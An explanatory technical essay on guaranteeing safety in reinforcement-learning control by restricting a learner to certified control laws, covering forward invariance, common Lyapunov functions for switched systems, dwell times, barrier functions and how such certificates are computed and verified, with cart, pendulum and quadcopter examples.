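The robot arm has three joints and has to stretch out horizontally and stop there, with a penalty that grows with its distance from that position and the torque it uses. Perkins and Barto started with five control laws. Three move the arm straight to the goal with different amounts of effort, and two fold it up first, which makes it easier to swing. Only one of the five, the base law, lowers the chosen Lyapunov function L from every state. They modified the other four to do the same. Each modified law applies its original formula when L is at least 0.1 and the formula lowers L by at least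 0.1 per second. Otherwise, it applies the base law. This method works for almost any control law and resembles a safety filter built into each action.

The table gives average costs per trial. "Restricted" learners chose among the base law and the four modified laws, while "free" learners chose among the five original laws.

| | Restricted, no disturbance | Free, no disturbance | Restricted, disturbed | Free, disturbed |
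|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 rounds of tests | 445 | 2,219 | 458 | 1,168 |
| Last 100 rounds of tests | 320 | 284 | 327 | 308 |
| Last 100 rounds of learning | 353 | 442 | 360 | 474 |
| Worst single test | 2,412 | 244,510 | 2,488 | 244,580 |

The free learners' final policies were better, but only with exploration switched off. In the learning trials, where one action in ten was random, the restricted learners had lower costs even at the end of training, because a random choice from their library did less damage. By this measure, a controller that has to keep learning while in use would do better with the restriction. The worst cases for the two kinds of learner differ by a factor of about 100.

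In these experiments, Perkins and Barto measured how reliably and efficiently each learner reached its goal, but they did not count safety violations. In the first three rows of the pendulum table, the motor switches off at an energy of 2, so all three learners stayed within the energy limit, whether or not their control laws were based on Lyapunov functions. The results are good evidence that a restricted class prevents very bad behaviour early in training, but the evidence for safety in the narrow sense comes from the proof.

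### Two guarantees compared

Both designs now have a theorem behind them, and the theorems cover different policies.

| | Penalty above the threshold | Restricted class |
|---|---|---|
| Which policies are safe | every optimal policy | every policy in the class |
| When | once the learner follows an optimal policy | at all times, including training |
| From which starts | every viable state | every state in X |
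| Reward | the highest any safe policy can earn | at most the highest within the class |

The penalty result applies only to optimal policies, and a policy can come very close to the optimum and still be unsafe. Suppose the system receives a reward of 1 per step and a penalty of 200 for failure, with γ = 0.99. A policy that stays safe forever has a value of 100. A policy that works for 1,000 steps and then crashes has a value of about 99.987, because discounting reduces such a distant penalty to almost nothing. A learner would need extremely accurate estimates to tell the two apart. With a restricted class, safety doesn't depend on the accuracy of the estimates.

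In return, the penalty result covers more starting states and gives up no reward. Massiani and colleagues note that methods which keep every intermediate controller safe typically restrict exploration and often converge to a controller that is safe but suboptimal. The arm and the pendulum both showed this. A suitable X can also be hard to find, since not every subset of the viable states can be made invariant.

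When a learner flies a real drone, the designer can't be sure that training will reach the exact optimum, and crashes along the way do damage. Without these two problems, the penalty would be the better choice.

### What the class guarantee depends on

The induction guarantees safety only if the function F in it describes the real system correctly. The library keeps the cart in the disc because, in the model, the motor delivers whatever force the law commands. Suppose the real motor can deliver only 0.5. At p = 0.8 and v = 0.6, on the edge of the disc, all three laws command a braking force of at least 0.8. The cart stops at p = 1.16, outside the safe box, whichever law the learner picks. An error in the model can thus make every policy in the class unsafe at once. Tsai and colleagues accordingly limit their guarantee to a quadcopter that matches the nominal model exactly, with no delay and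 no motor at its limit.

Even a simulator can differ from the model. Perkins and Barto's program computed the pendulum's motion in steps of a hundredth of a second, so the energy usually overshot 2 by around 0.0001 before the motor switched off. They had to add a small braking torque to make the simulation match the theory.

The system also has to start inside X, because otherwise the induction has no base case. A cart at p = 0.9 and v = 0.9 is in the safe box but outside the disc, and even the most heavily damped law in the library lets it reach p = 1.09. The same problem arises when a gust of wind pushes a drone out of its certified set.

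Finally, the safe set has to be defined to exclude every hazard. In their September paper, Tsai and colleagues define safety as limits on 14 tracking errors, such as how far the quadcopter is from its planned position, and they point out that their proof doesn't cover other physical constraints. If the planned path runs through a tree, the quadcopter can stay within all 14 limits while flying into it. Reward penalties have the same weakness because they discourage only the hazards they are defined to cover.

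The method needs a model, and Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a designer who knows the equations of motion could simply train the learner in simulation. They argue that online learning makes sense when the designer knows only that the system belongs to some family. They conjecture, but did not test, that the same method would work with a function that decreases for every member of the family, and that the learner could then adapt to the particular machine it controls. Even with a perfect simulator, the designer may still want a proof that the learned policy is safe.

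### Forward invariance among policies

The term "forward invariant" also appears in work that guarantees something quite different. Sun, Kim and How, in *FISAR* (2020), apply it to the learner's parameters, the numbers θ inside the neural network that define its policy. For each θ, let C(θ) be the policy's expected total cost minus the budget, so that a policy meets its budget when C(θ) ≤ 0. Training moves θ, and Sun and colleagues allow only those updates for which

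rate of change of C ≤ −α(C)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example C times a positive constant. When a policy is exactly at its budget, the right-hand side is zero and no permitted update can raise the cost. The set of policies that meet the budget is therefore forward invariant. If training starts with a policy that is over budget, the excess shrinks towards zero.

Here the policy stays inside the set as training proceeds, but the set does not confine the cart as it moves along the track. Because the budget limits only average cost, the system can still enter unsafe states on a particular run. Violations can also occur early in training, because a randomly initialised policy will often start outside the set.

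Sun and colleagues draw this contrast themselves. They argue that their version needs no model of the system and that it evaluates a whole run at once, whereas correcting one action at a time can overlook later consequences. They tested it on a particle that has to reach a goal without passing through obstacles. The particle moves by the same equations as the cart, but in two dimensions. Over five training runs, the average violation fell almost steadily until the policy met its constraint, while a Lagrangian method never met it.

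A budget of zero would rule out violations, but training can easily break that guarantee. A policy that meets this budget has the lowest possible C, so the slope of C with respect to θ is zero there. To first order, no update changes C, so the budget permits every update. But training changes θ in steps of finite size, and a single step can make a safe policy unsafe. In a restricted class, every value of θ gives a safe policy, so the training algorithm can change θ in any direction and by any amount.

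## Why laws that are safe alone can be unsafe in combination

The cart's soft law keeps the disc invariant and its stiff law keeps the ellipse invariant, but a learner that switches between laws needs one set that all of them keep invariant. Without such a set, the system can leave any bounded region even though each law alone would bring it to rest.

### Two stable laws that diverge together

Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, give a pair of laws for a state z = (x, y):

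- law 1: x' = −0.2x − 2y, y' = x − 0.2y
- law 2: x' = −0.2x − y, y' = 2x − 0.2y

In matrix form these are z' = A₁z and z' = A₂z, with A₁ = [[−0.2, −2], [1, −0.2]] and A₂ = [[−0.2, −1], [2, −0.2]]. Under either law, the state spirals counterclockwise toward the origin. Each turn takes 4.44 seconds and reduces the distance from the origin to 41% of its previous value.

But the spirals are stretched in different directions. The −0.2 terms act as damping. Without them, law 1 would move the state around a wide ellipse, x² + 2y² = constant, and law 2 would move it around a tall one, 2x² + y² = constant.

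Suppose the controller uses law 2 in the first and third quadrants and law 1 in the other two. Without damping, the tall ellipse would take the state from (1, 0) to (0, √2). The quarter turn takes π/(2√2) = 1.11 seconds, during which damping multiplies the distance by exp(−0.2π/(2√2)) = 0.80, so the state reaches the y axis at a distance of √2 × 0.80 = 1.13. Law 1 then takes over, and its wide ellipse stretches the distance by a factor of √2 again on the way to the negative x axis. With damping included, the distance grows by a factor of 1.13 per quarter turn and 1.65 per full turn. After ten turns, or 44 seconds, the state is 145 times as far out as at the start.

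There are 16 policies that assign one law to each quadrant. Each quadrant that departs from the diverging pattern halves the growth per turn:

| Quadrants that match the diverging pattern | Number of policies | Distance after one turn, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

The best policy makes the state converge much faster than either law alone, so a designer has good reason to let a learner switch between the laws. But the learner can then also choose the one policy that makes the state diverge. It may try that policy early in training, when its estimates are still arbitrary, and a reward for speed would favour that policy even after training.

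Tests that choose between laws at random could easily miss the danger. If a learner picks a law at random ten times a second, the two laws roughly average out, and the average of A₁ and A₂ spirals inward. Regular patterns are a better test, but passing them doesn't always prove stability. According to *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025), a two-dimensional linear system is stable under all switching if it is stable under every constant and every periodic pattern, but, as the title indicates, this does not hold in general.

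The same thing can happen to the cart with two lightly damped laws, a weak spring u = −p − 0.2v and a strong spring u = −4p − 0.2v. If the cart starts at rest at p = 0.7, either law alone keeps it within 0.7 of the middle. But if the controller uses the strong spring while the cart moves toward the middle and the weak spring while it moves away, the cart passes the middle at a speed of 1.29 and doesn't stop until p = −1.11, outside the safe box. Each half-swing takes the cart 1.59 times as far from the middle as the one before.

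### One Lyapunov function for all laws

The remedy is a single function that falls under every law. Let P be a symmetric matrix with zᵀPz > 0 for every z other than zero, and let Q be another such matrix. Suppose that

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every law i in the library

where the inequality means that zᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)z ≤ −zᵀQz for every z. Define V(z) = zᵀPz. While law i is active,

V' = (Aᵢz)ᵀPz + zᵀPAᵢz = zᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)z ≤ −zᵀQz

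which is negative everywhere except at the origin. When the learner switches, the law changes but the state does not jump. V is also the same function before and after the switch, so its value does not jump either. V therefore falls throughout, whichever laws the learner picks and whenever it changes them. If V is at most ρ at the start, it stays at most ρ. The set of states with V ≤ ρ, called a sublevel set, is forward invariant under every policy that uses the library. In two dimensions it is an ellipse.

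A function like V is called a common Lyapunov function. Liberzon (2023) points out in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* that the conditions on P are linear matrix inequalities, which efficient numerical methods can solve. A suitable P exists for the cart's soft and stiff laws.

No P can work for the pair that diverges, because after one full turn of the diverging pattern the state points in the same direction and is 1.65 times as long, so zᵀPz is 2.7 times as large for any P. Each law does have its own quadratic function that decreases under that law. For law 1, V₁ = x² + 2y² falls at the rate 0.4V₁. Under law 2, V₁ changes at the rate −0.4V₁ + 6xy, which is positive in most of the first and third quadrants, where the diverging policy uses law 2.

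Stable laws whose matrices commute (A₁A₂ = A₂A₁) always share a P, and Liberzon describes how to build it by solving one equation per law in sequence. This does not help with the cart, where the matrices of two feedback laws with different gains never commute.

### The gap in the April proof

In their April paper, Tsai and colleagues describe the quadcopter by a vector z of 14 tracking errors. Under a list of gains k, the errors obey

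z' = A(k)z − Br

where r is the fourth derivative of the planned position and B is a fixed matrix that determines which errors r affects. Theorem 1 assumes that r is bounded and that A(k) is stable for every admissible k. It then gives each k its own matrix P(k) and shows that zᵀP(k)z falls whenever the errors are large enough compared with r. For a single gain list that never changes, this part of the argument is sound.

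The paper's proof shows only that each admissible gain list k keeps its own set, where zᵀP(k)z ≤ ρ, forward invariant. This set changes with k, so the system can leave it once the learner switches to different gains. The paper nonetheless concludes that the set is forward invariant under every admissible gain list and claims safety "independently of the selected action sequence".

The two-spring example shows that this claim is false under the theorem's assumptions, even for a quadcopter. In the model, the heading error follows the same equations as the cart, with angular acceleration in place of force. The heading is stable with gains of 1 and 0.2, with gains of 4 and 0.2, and with any gains in between. But switching between the two pairs, as with the springs, makes each swing 1.59 times as large as the last.

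This does not show that the library in the paper was unsafe. None of its simulated flights ended unsafely, even when the controller picked gains at random, although random picks are a weak test for the reason given above. In the simulations, Tsai and colleagues also held each choice for a fixed number of time steps to avoid excessive switching, but the theorem does not use this restriction.

A second problem arises even without switching. The April paper defines the safe set as a ball, ‖z‖ < δ, and calls it forward invariant if the errors die out under every gain list. But errors that eventually die out may grow first, as they did when the cart left the disc under its stiff law. Under that law, starting from p = −1 and v = 0.3, the cart's distance from the origin grows from 1.04 to 1.11 within about a fifth of a second, so the cart leaves a ball with δ = 1.05.

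### The September theorem

The September paper closes the gap by requiring one P and one Q for the whole library. Its Theorem 1 extends the proof above to a system with the disturbance r. The extra term in V' is at most 2‖PB‖‖z‖‖r‖. Tsai and colleagues split it with the inequality 2ab ≤ εa² + b²/ε and obtain

V' ≤ −α‖z‖² + β‖r‖²

with α = λ_min(Q) − ε and β = ‖PB‖²/ε, for any positive ε below λ_min(Q). Here λ_min and λ_max are a matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues. Since α and β are the same for every law, the bound holds through any sequence of switches.

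Corollary 1 turns this bound into a forward-invariant set. On the boundary V = ρ, ‖z‖² is at least ρ/λ_max(P). If ‖r‖ never exceeds r̄, then V cannot rise there as long as

ρ ≥ λ_max(P)βr̄²/α

The set must also fit within the limits on the 14 errors, which sets a maximum for ρ. More abrupt changes in the planned path increase r̄ and require a larger set. If the changes are too abrupt, even the smallest invariant set that the corollary can certify exceeds the limits, and the proof does not apply.

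The April paper's condition on ρ leaves out the factor λ_max(P). Suppose α, β and r̄ are all 1 and λ_max(P) is 10. The April condition then allows ρ = 1.1. Some states on the boundary of the set V ≤ 1.1 have ‖z‖² = 0.11, and there the upper bound on V' is 0.89, so V may rise. For the same values, the September condition requires ρ to be at least 10.

A common P is more restrictive than a separate function for each law (September paper, Remark 1), but it lets the learner change laws at any decision without waiting.

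The restriction can rule out useful libraries. Tsai and colleagues certified a library of 81 gain lists in which the fastest and slowest position laws act at 1.2 and 0.8 times the nominal speed. They then built a second library of 81 gain lists, widening those speeds to 1.6 and 0.6 times nominal. Every law in the wider library is stable on its own, but their search did not find a common P for the library. They add that another kind of proof might still cover it.

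### Waiting before each switch

One such proof uses a dwell time, which Wirth, in *A Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Linear Systems with Dwell Times*, defines as the minimum time between switches. In the diverging example, law 1 has the function V₁ = x² + 2y² and law 2 has V₂ = 2x² + y². Each decays as exp(−0.4t) under its own law. In any state, neither function is more than twice the other, so a switch at most doubles the value that counts. If the learner has to keep each law for a time τ, the value changes from one switch to the next by a factor of at most

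2 exp(−0.4τ)

which is below 1 if τ exceeds ln 2/0.4 = 1.73 seconds. The diverging pattern switches every 1.11 seconds, so this rule excludes it. The same calculation gives a sufficient dwell time for any finite library of stable linear laws.

With ten decisions a second, the learner has to keep each law for 18 decisions. If it picks a poor one, even by random exploration, it cannot correct the mistake for almost two seconds. The safe set also has to be larger. A common function keeps the state inside one ellipse, but with the dwell time, a state that starts in the ellipse V₁ ≤ 1 under law 1 may later be anywhere in that ellipse or in V₂ ≤ 1, so the safe set has to contain both.

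A designer who relaxes the rule to limit only the average time between switches, which allows a few quick ones, may lose the guarantee of stability. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* gives an example in which requiring a minimum time between switches guarantees stability, but requiring the same time only on average does not.

### Switching only in certain states

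Designers can also restrict where the learner may switch. In the method of multiple Lyapunov functions, each law i has its own function Vᵢ, which decreases while that law is active. The learner may switch from law i to law j only in states where Vⱼ is lower than Vᵢ. The value of the active law's function therefore decreases both between switches and at each switch.

Huang and colleagues represent these functions with neural networks. After each round of training, a solver searches for states that violate a condition and adds them to the training data, and this repeats until the solver finds none. The method cannot allow switching in both directions in the same state, because each function would have to be lower than the other.

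For the diverging pair, Huang and colleagues allow a switch from law 1 to law 2 only in a 0.4-by-0.4 box around (0, −2), and from law 2 to law 1 only in a box of the same size around (2, 0). With this restriction, their method finds suitable functions outside a small disc around the origin. But the restriction leaves a learner very little to choose, because the system can switch at most once per run. Right after a switch to law 2, 2x² + y² is at most 4.92, and it keeps falling. It is at least 6.48 everywhere in the box where the system could switch back, so the system never reaches that box. The same argument applies in the other direction. Larger boxes might allow more switches.

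Huang and colleagues check their conditions within a distance of 6 from the origin, but law 2 alone takes the state from (6, 0) to a distance of 6.8. To guarantee safety, a designer would also have to find a smaller set that the system cannot leave, as with the April paper's ball.

### Common functions that are not quadratic

A library can be safe under free switching even when its laws have no common P. Martin and Dayawansa (1996), in *On the existence of a Lyapunov function*, proved that a finite family of linear laws is stable under all switching exactly when the laws have a common Lyapunov function. They also gave an example in which that function cannot be quadratic, so no common P exists.

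Raising the diverging pair's damping from 0.2 to 0.4 makes it stable under all switching. This can be checked with Dayawansa and Martin's method, which, as Liberzon explains it, follows whichever law points further outward in each state. If the system comes to rest under this worst-case switching, it does so under any other. With the higher damping, the worst pattern switches about 7 degrees away from the axes and reduces the distance from the origin by about 8% per quarter turn.

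Yet no single P works for both laws. Turning the plane by 90 degrees swaps the two laws, so if some P worked for both, the turned version of P would too, and so would their sum. That sum is always a multiple of x² + y². But in the state (1, −1), law 1 gives x' = 1.6 and y' = 1.4, so x² + y² rises at a rate of 0.4 and fails the condition.

*Stability of uniformly bounded switched systems and Observability* (2012) gives a borderline case, due to Paolo Mason. Its two laws are, with rounded numbers,

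- x' = −x − y, y' = x − y
- x' = −x − 5.83y, y' = 0.17x − y

The function V = x² + 5.83y² falls at the rate 2(x − 2.41y)² under the first law and 2(x + 2.41y)² under the second. Neither rate is ever negative, so V never rises, but each rate is zero along a line, where V does not fall. The paper shows that the pair is stable however the controller switches between the two laws, and that no quadratic function falls strictly under both.

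V is good enough for safety alone because it never rises, but it leaves no margin for disturbances. On those two lines, nothing offsets even a small outward push, so the September proof for the quadcopter would not work with such a function.

Non-quadratic Lyapunov functions can give invariant sets that are not ellipses. *On Path-Complete Lyapunov Functions* (Philippe, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2017) describes a pair of discrete-time laws with no common quadratic Lyapunov function. The larger of 5x² + y² and x² + 5y² is a common Lyapunov function for the pair, so the overlap of two ellipses is forward invariant under both laws.

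Polynomials are a more general option. Mason, Boscain and Chitour proved in *Common Polynomial Lyapunov Functions for Linear Switched Systems* (2004) that every linear system that is stable under all switching has a common polynomial Lyapunov function. They also proved that no fixed degree is high enough for all such systems, even with two laws in two dimensions. So if a search at degree four or six fails, a higher degree might still work. Philippe and colleagues note that stability under all switching is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

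The search also grows quickly with the polynomial's degree. *Lyapunov Differential Equation Hierarchy and Polynomial Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (Abate, Klett and colleagues, 2019) turns the search for a polynomial into a search for a quadratic function of a larger system, whose variables are products of the original ones. For the quadcopter's 14 errors, a quadratic function has 105 unknown numbers. In this formulation, a polynomial of degree four has 5,565 and one of degree six has 157,080.

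The quadcopter's structure makes the problem much smaller. Its gains act separately on the three directions of motion and on the heading, so a designer can look for one function per direction and add them up. Each direction has four errors, which gives 55 unknowns at degree four. The designer could therefore test with little computation whether the wider library of 81 laws is safe under free switching after all.

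## How forward invariance is checked

A designer can prove that a set is forward invariant by showing that the motion never points outward at any state on the set's boundary. There is no need to follow the system for all future time.

### Nagumo's condition

Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that a system can stay inside a set from every starting state in it exactly when its velocity at each boundary state points into the set or along its edge. The theorem applies to any closed set (one that includes its own boundary) and any system whose velocity varies continuously with the state. It is the first theorem in his German paper, which Menner and Lavretsky translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024).

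The theorem guarantees only that at least one solution stays in the set, because some equations have several solutions from the same start. For example, if x' = 2√x when x is positive and x' = 0 otherwise, the velocity is zero at the edge of the set x ≤ 0, so the condition holds. Starting from x = 0, one solution stays at 0 forever, but another, x = t², leaves the set immediately.

Nagumo gives two ways to exclude such cases. The first requires Lipschitz equations, in which the velocities at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Every solution then stays in the set. The second requires motion at the boundary to point strictly inward, and then the equations only need to be continuous. Each of the cart's laws is Lipschitz. The force jumps when the learner changes laws, but this happens at most ten times a second, so the argument applies to each interval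 between decisions in turn.

Designers usually describe the set by a function h that is zero on the boundary and positive inside. Nagumo's condition then becomes

h' ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

where h' is the rate of change of h along the motion. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) adds that the slope of h must not be zero on the boundary. For example, h = x³ describes the set x ≥ 0, but its slope at x = 0 is zero. There h' is zero too, even if the system is moving left at full speed. For sets with corners, such as the cart's box, *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the general form, in which the velocity at each boundary state must lie in the tangent cone, the set of directions that lead into the set or along its edge.

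A barrier function extends the condition to the whole set:

h' ≥ −α(h) wherever h ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = 2h. On the boundary, the condition reduces to Nagumo's. Inside the set, h may fall, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does. The proof compares h with a quantity y that obeys y' = −α(y). If y never drops below zero, neither does h. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) identifies which comparison equations are suitable.

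Earlier barrier conditions required h' ≥ 0 throughout the set. *Control Barrier Functions* notes that this is stronger than necessary, since it makes every smaller set h ≥ c forward invariant too. A common Lyapunov function V meets this stricter condition with h = ρ − V. For a proof made in advance, it is enough to check h' ≥ 0 on the boundary. A safety filter needs the condition h' ≥ −α(h) because it has to start correcting the system before the system reaches the boundary.

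On its own, the cart's position limit fails all of these tests. With h = 1 − p, h' = −v, which is negative whenever the cart moves right and does not depend on the force. The usual remedy is to add a speed limit that tightens near the edge, such as v ≤ 1 − p, and check the smaller set that meets both limits. Since the force affects v, a strong enough motor can enforce the new limit. Control engineers call this construction a high-order barrier function.

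### The full check for the cart

The cart's library holds the soft law, u = −p − 2v, and the stiff law, u = −4p − 4v. The disc and the ellipse considered so far each work for only one of them. The function

V = 4p² + 2pv + v²

works for both. Its matrix is P = [[4, 1], [1, 1]]. In the form z' = Az, with z = (p, v), the soft law has A = [[0, 1], [−1, −2]] and the stiff law has A = [[0, 1], [−4, −4]]. Multiplying out AᵀP + PA gives

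- soft: [[−2, 1], [1, −2]]
- stiff: [[−8, −4], [−4, −6]]

so V changes at the rates

- soft: V' = −2p² + 2pv − 2v² = −p² − v² − (p − v)²
- stiff: V' = −8p² − 8pv − 6v² = −8(p + v/2)² − 4v²

Under each law, the rate of change of V is the negative of a sum of squares, and it is zero only when the cart rests at p = 0. Every ellipse V ≤ ρ is therefore forward invariant under both laws, even if the controller switches between them in any order.

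The designer now looks for the largest of these ellipses that fits in the safe box. On the ellipse V = ρ, the largest value of the i-th variable is the square root of ρ(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of P. Tsai and colleagues turn this into a formula for the largest permitted ρ, the minimum over all variables of

(limit on variable i)² / (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

For the cart, the diagonal entries of P⁻¹ are 1/3 and 4/3. The position limit gives 1/(1/3) = 3, and the speed limit gives 4/(4/3) = 3. The certified set is therefore

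4p² + 2pv + v² ≤ 3

and it touches all four sides of the box. Its area is 3π/√3 = 5.44 (the square root is that of the determinant of P), which is 68% of the box's area of 8.

The remaining 32% includes states that are safe. For example, a cart at p = 0.6 and v = 0.8 stays well inside the box under either law alone, but V is 3.04 there, so the state is just outside the certified set. A different P can raise the certified share to about 75%, but at that limit V no longer decreases in some states under the soft law, so the proof has no margin for disturbances.

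With the original P there is a margin. Suppose that wind, or a slope in the track, adds an unknown acceleration d that never exceeds d̄ in either direction. The September theorem needs one matrix Q for both laws, and here Q can be the identity matrix, because V' ≤ −(p² + v²) under each law. The disturbance acts on v alone, so B = (0, 1), PB = (1, 1) and ‖PB‖² = 2. With ε = 1/2, which gives the best result, α = 1/2 and β = 4. The largest eigenvalue of P is 4.30. The ellipse with ρ = 3 stays forward invariant if

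3 ≥ 4.30 × 4 × d̄² / 0.5 = 34.4 d̄²

which holds for d̄ up to about 0.295. If the units are metres and seconds, this is the acceleration from tilting the track by 1.7 degrees.

The theorem's bound is slightly cautious. Calculating V' directly at every state on the boundary gives a wind limit of 0.32 under the soft law and 3.4 under the stiff law. The soft law therefore sets the limit for the whole library, and a designer who expects more wind would do better to remove the soft law than to look for a theorem with a tighter bound.

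All of these calculations assume a known bound on the disturbance. *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a barrier condition that does not require this bound. It uses a function that grows without limit as the system approaches the edge of the safe set, so it outweighs any bounded disturbance once the system is close enough. But the controller may need very large forces near the edge, which a real motor may be unable to deliver.

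### How a computer finds P

For two variables, a designer can find P by hand. Write P = [[a, b], [b, c]]. For the soft law, AᵀP + PA is then

[[−2b, a − 2b − c], [a − 2b − c, 2b − 4c]]

and each entry is a sum of multiples of the unknowns. The stiff law gives a similar matrix. Conditions of this kind are the linear matrix inequalities mentioned earlier. If two matrices P satisfy them, so does their average, so the solutions form one connected region without separate pockets in which a search could get stuck. With b = c = 1, every a between 1.08 and 5 works for the cart, and a = 4 gives the largest ellipse in the box.

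A failed search is harder to interpret, since the solver may have stopped for numerical reasons. King and Nathanson (2006), in *On the existence of a common quadratic Lyapunov function*, describe what would prove that no P exists. Two stable matrices A and B have no common P exactly when there are nonzero matrices X and Y, with no negative eigenvalues, such that

AX + XAᵀ + BY + YBᵀ = 0

A solver that returns such a pair has settled the question.

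Shorten and Narendra gave a much quicker test for many pairs of laws. They stated it for companion matrices, the form that the cart's matrices have. In this form, each row but the last defines one variable as the rate of change of the one before, and the last row contains the gains. King and Nathanson state more generally that two stable matrices A and B whose difference has rank one have a common P exactly when AB has no negative real eigenvalue. The difference has rank one when the two laws act through a single motor.

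If AB has a negative real eigenvalue, no P works for both laws. Suppose that ABw = −μw for some nonzero state w and some μ > 0, and let s = Bw, so that As = −μw. If P worked for both laws, V would fall under B at w, so wᵀPBw = wᵀPs would be negative. V would also fall under A at s, so sᵀPAs = −μsᵀPw would be negative, which makes sᵀPw positive. This is a contradiction, because P is symmetric and so wᵀPs = sᵀPw. The converse, that a P exists whenever AB has no such eigenvalue, is the hard part of the theorem.

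| Pair of laws | Eigenvalues of AB | Common P? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft and stiff | 1.5 ± 1.3i | yes |
| u = −p − 0.2v and u = −4p − 0.2v | −1.0 and −3.9 | no |

The second pair is the two lightly damped springs that drove the cart out of its box. If both springs have damping c instead of 0.2, the test shows that they have a common P exactly when c is greater than 1. The test does not cover the diverging pair from Huang and colleagues, because the difference between those matrices has rank two.

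In a larger library, a single pair that fails the test rules out a common matrix P. Even if every pair passes, a common P may not exist, because different pairs may need different matrices. A quadcopter's laws act through several inputs, so a designer would apply the test to one direction of motion at a time. This could show whether the wider library of 81 laws, for which Tsai and colleagues found no P, really has none.

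Switching can also make a safety filter unstable, because the system moves under one law while the filter is idle and under another while it intervenes. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (Lawan, Carrasco and Su, 2026) discusses a known example with two masses joined by a flexible link. Both modes are stable, but the system switches between them repeatedly and diverges. For linear systems with one limit of this type, Lawan and colleagues use the eigenvalue test to derive the exact condition for a common P. They also construct a controller that never triggers the filter.

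### Polynomial and nonlinear systems

When the equations of motion are nonlinear, an ellipse may fit poorly and the condition on V' is no longer a matrix inequality. If the equations are polynomials, the designer can use a sum-of-squares program, which searches for a polynomial V together with a way to write V and −V' as sums of squares, as in the cart's two rates. Sums of squares are never negative, so this proves the inequality for all states. The method can miss valid functions because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

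The computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables, as it does in the search for polynomials for the quadcopter. A humanoid robot with 29 joints has at least 58 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint. For a general polynomial of degree four in 58 variables, the program has to find a matrix with about 1.6 million distinct entries. For degree six, the matrix has about 650 million.

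Barrier functions are also difficult to check because a program has to represent the boundary of a candidate set before it can check a condition there. *Verification of High-Order Control Barrier Functions by Computing Class K Functions* (2025) replaces the boundary condition with a stronger condition on a set that contains the boundary. A candidate set that fails the stronger condition may still be forward invariant.

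Reachability analysis calculates which states the system can reach. A forward analysis starts with a set of initial states and follows all of them together. If every trajectory stays safe and is back in the initial set after a fixed time, the same argument applies to every later period, so the system stays safe indefinitely. A backward analysis starts with the unsafe states and finds every state that leads to them.

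The Hamilton–Jacobi method checks forward invariance by solving an equation numerically, usually on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the cart and 10²⁸ for the quadcopter's 14 errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to controllers that do not know the state exactly.

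Other methods enclose the reachable states in simple shapes, which is faster but less precise. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that highly precise methods scale poorly when the controller is a neural network. Most tools for such systems work only forward, because tracing a set of states backward through a network is hard. FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis to reduce the computation needed.

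*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) considers machines modelled by ordinary equations plus a neural network that corrects the equations' errors. An earlier method was impractical for larger networks because it relied on mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation where some variables must be whole numbers. The 2026 method bounds the motion with intervals, so it can replace a search over all possible inputs with a finite number of evaluations.

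### Checking a neural network

Designers can also train a network to serve as the Lyapunov or barrier function and use a program to verify it. The program commonly divides the state space into small boxes and calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output in each. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the function is valid in a box, the program divides that box again.

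*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) verified five barrier functions this way. Three of them used networks with two layers of 64 units, and verifying them took 1.7, 5.8 and 25 seconds. The number of boxes ranged from about 1,400 to 25,000, so some problems were harder than others even with networks of the same size. A larger network took 145 seconds. The comparison method took 635 seconds on the easiest problem and timed out on two others.

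*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that checking the decrease of a learned Lyapunov function for a pendulum took less than a second and succeeded in every run. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also tests its method on small problems, a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables. Its Lyapunov networks have 321 to 342 parameters, and each run has 15 minutes on 14 parallel processes to certify the initial region. The paper replaces the continuous motion with steps of 0.05 seconds, so a proof for the real pendulum would also have to account for the error this introduces.

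Much larger systems can be verified if they consist of many similar parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) verified a platoon of 50 vehicles in 1,108 seconds on average by checking a reduced set of its members. Training and verifying the whole platoon did not finish within four hours. When new vehicles joined, reusing existing controllers cut the verification time from 236 seconds to 61.

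A restricted policy class also removes the need for repeated verification. The network only chooses among certified control laws, so the designer checks the laws once, before training, and the network can be of any size. If the network were itself the controller, the designer would have to verify it again after every training step that changed it.

### Estimates from sampled states

A designer can also check the condition at a sample of states. This is a proof if a limit on how fast V' can change guarantees that it stays negative between them. On the boundary of the cart's ellipse, V' is at most −0.80 under the soft law and changes by at most 12.4 per unit of distance, so checking one state shows that V' is negative within a distance of 0.064 of it. The boundary is about 9.6 long, so 75 evenly spaced states are enough to prove the condition for the soft law, and fewer are enough for the stiff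 law.

The boundary of the quadcopter's certified set has 13 dimensions. With 75 states along each, the same method would take about 10²⁴ checks.

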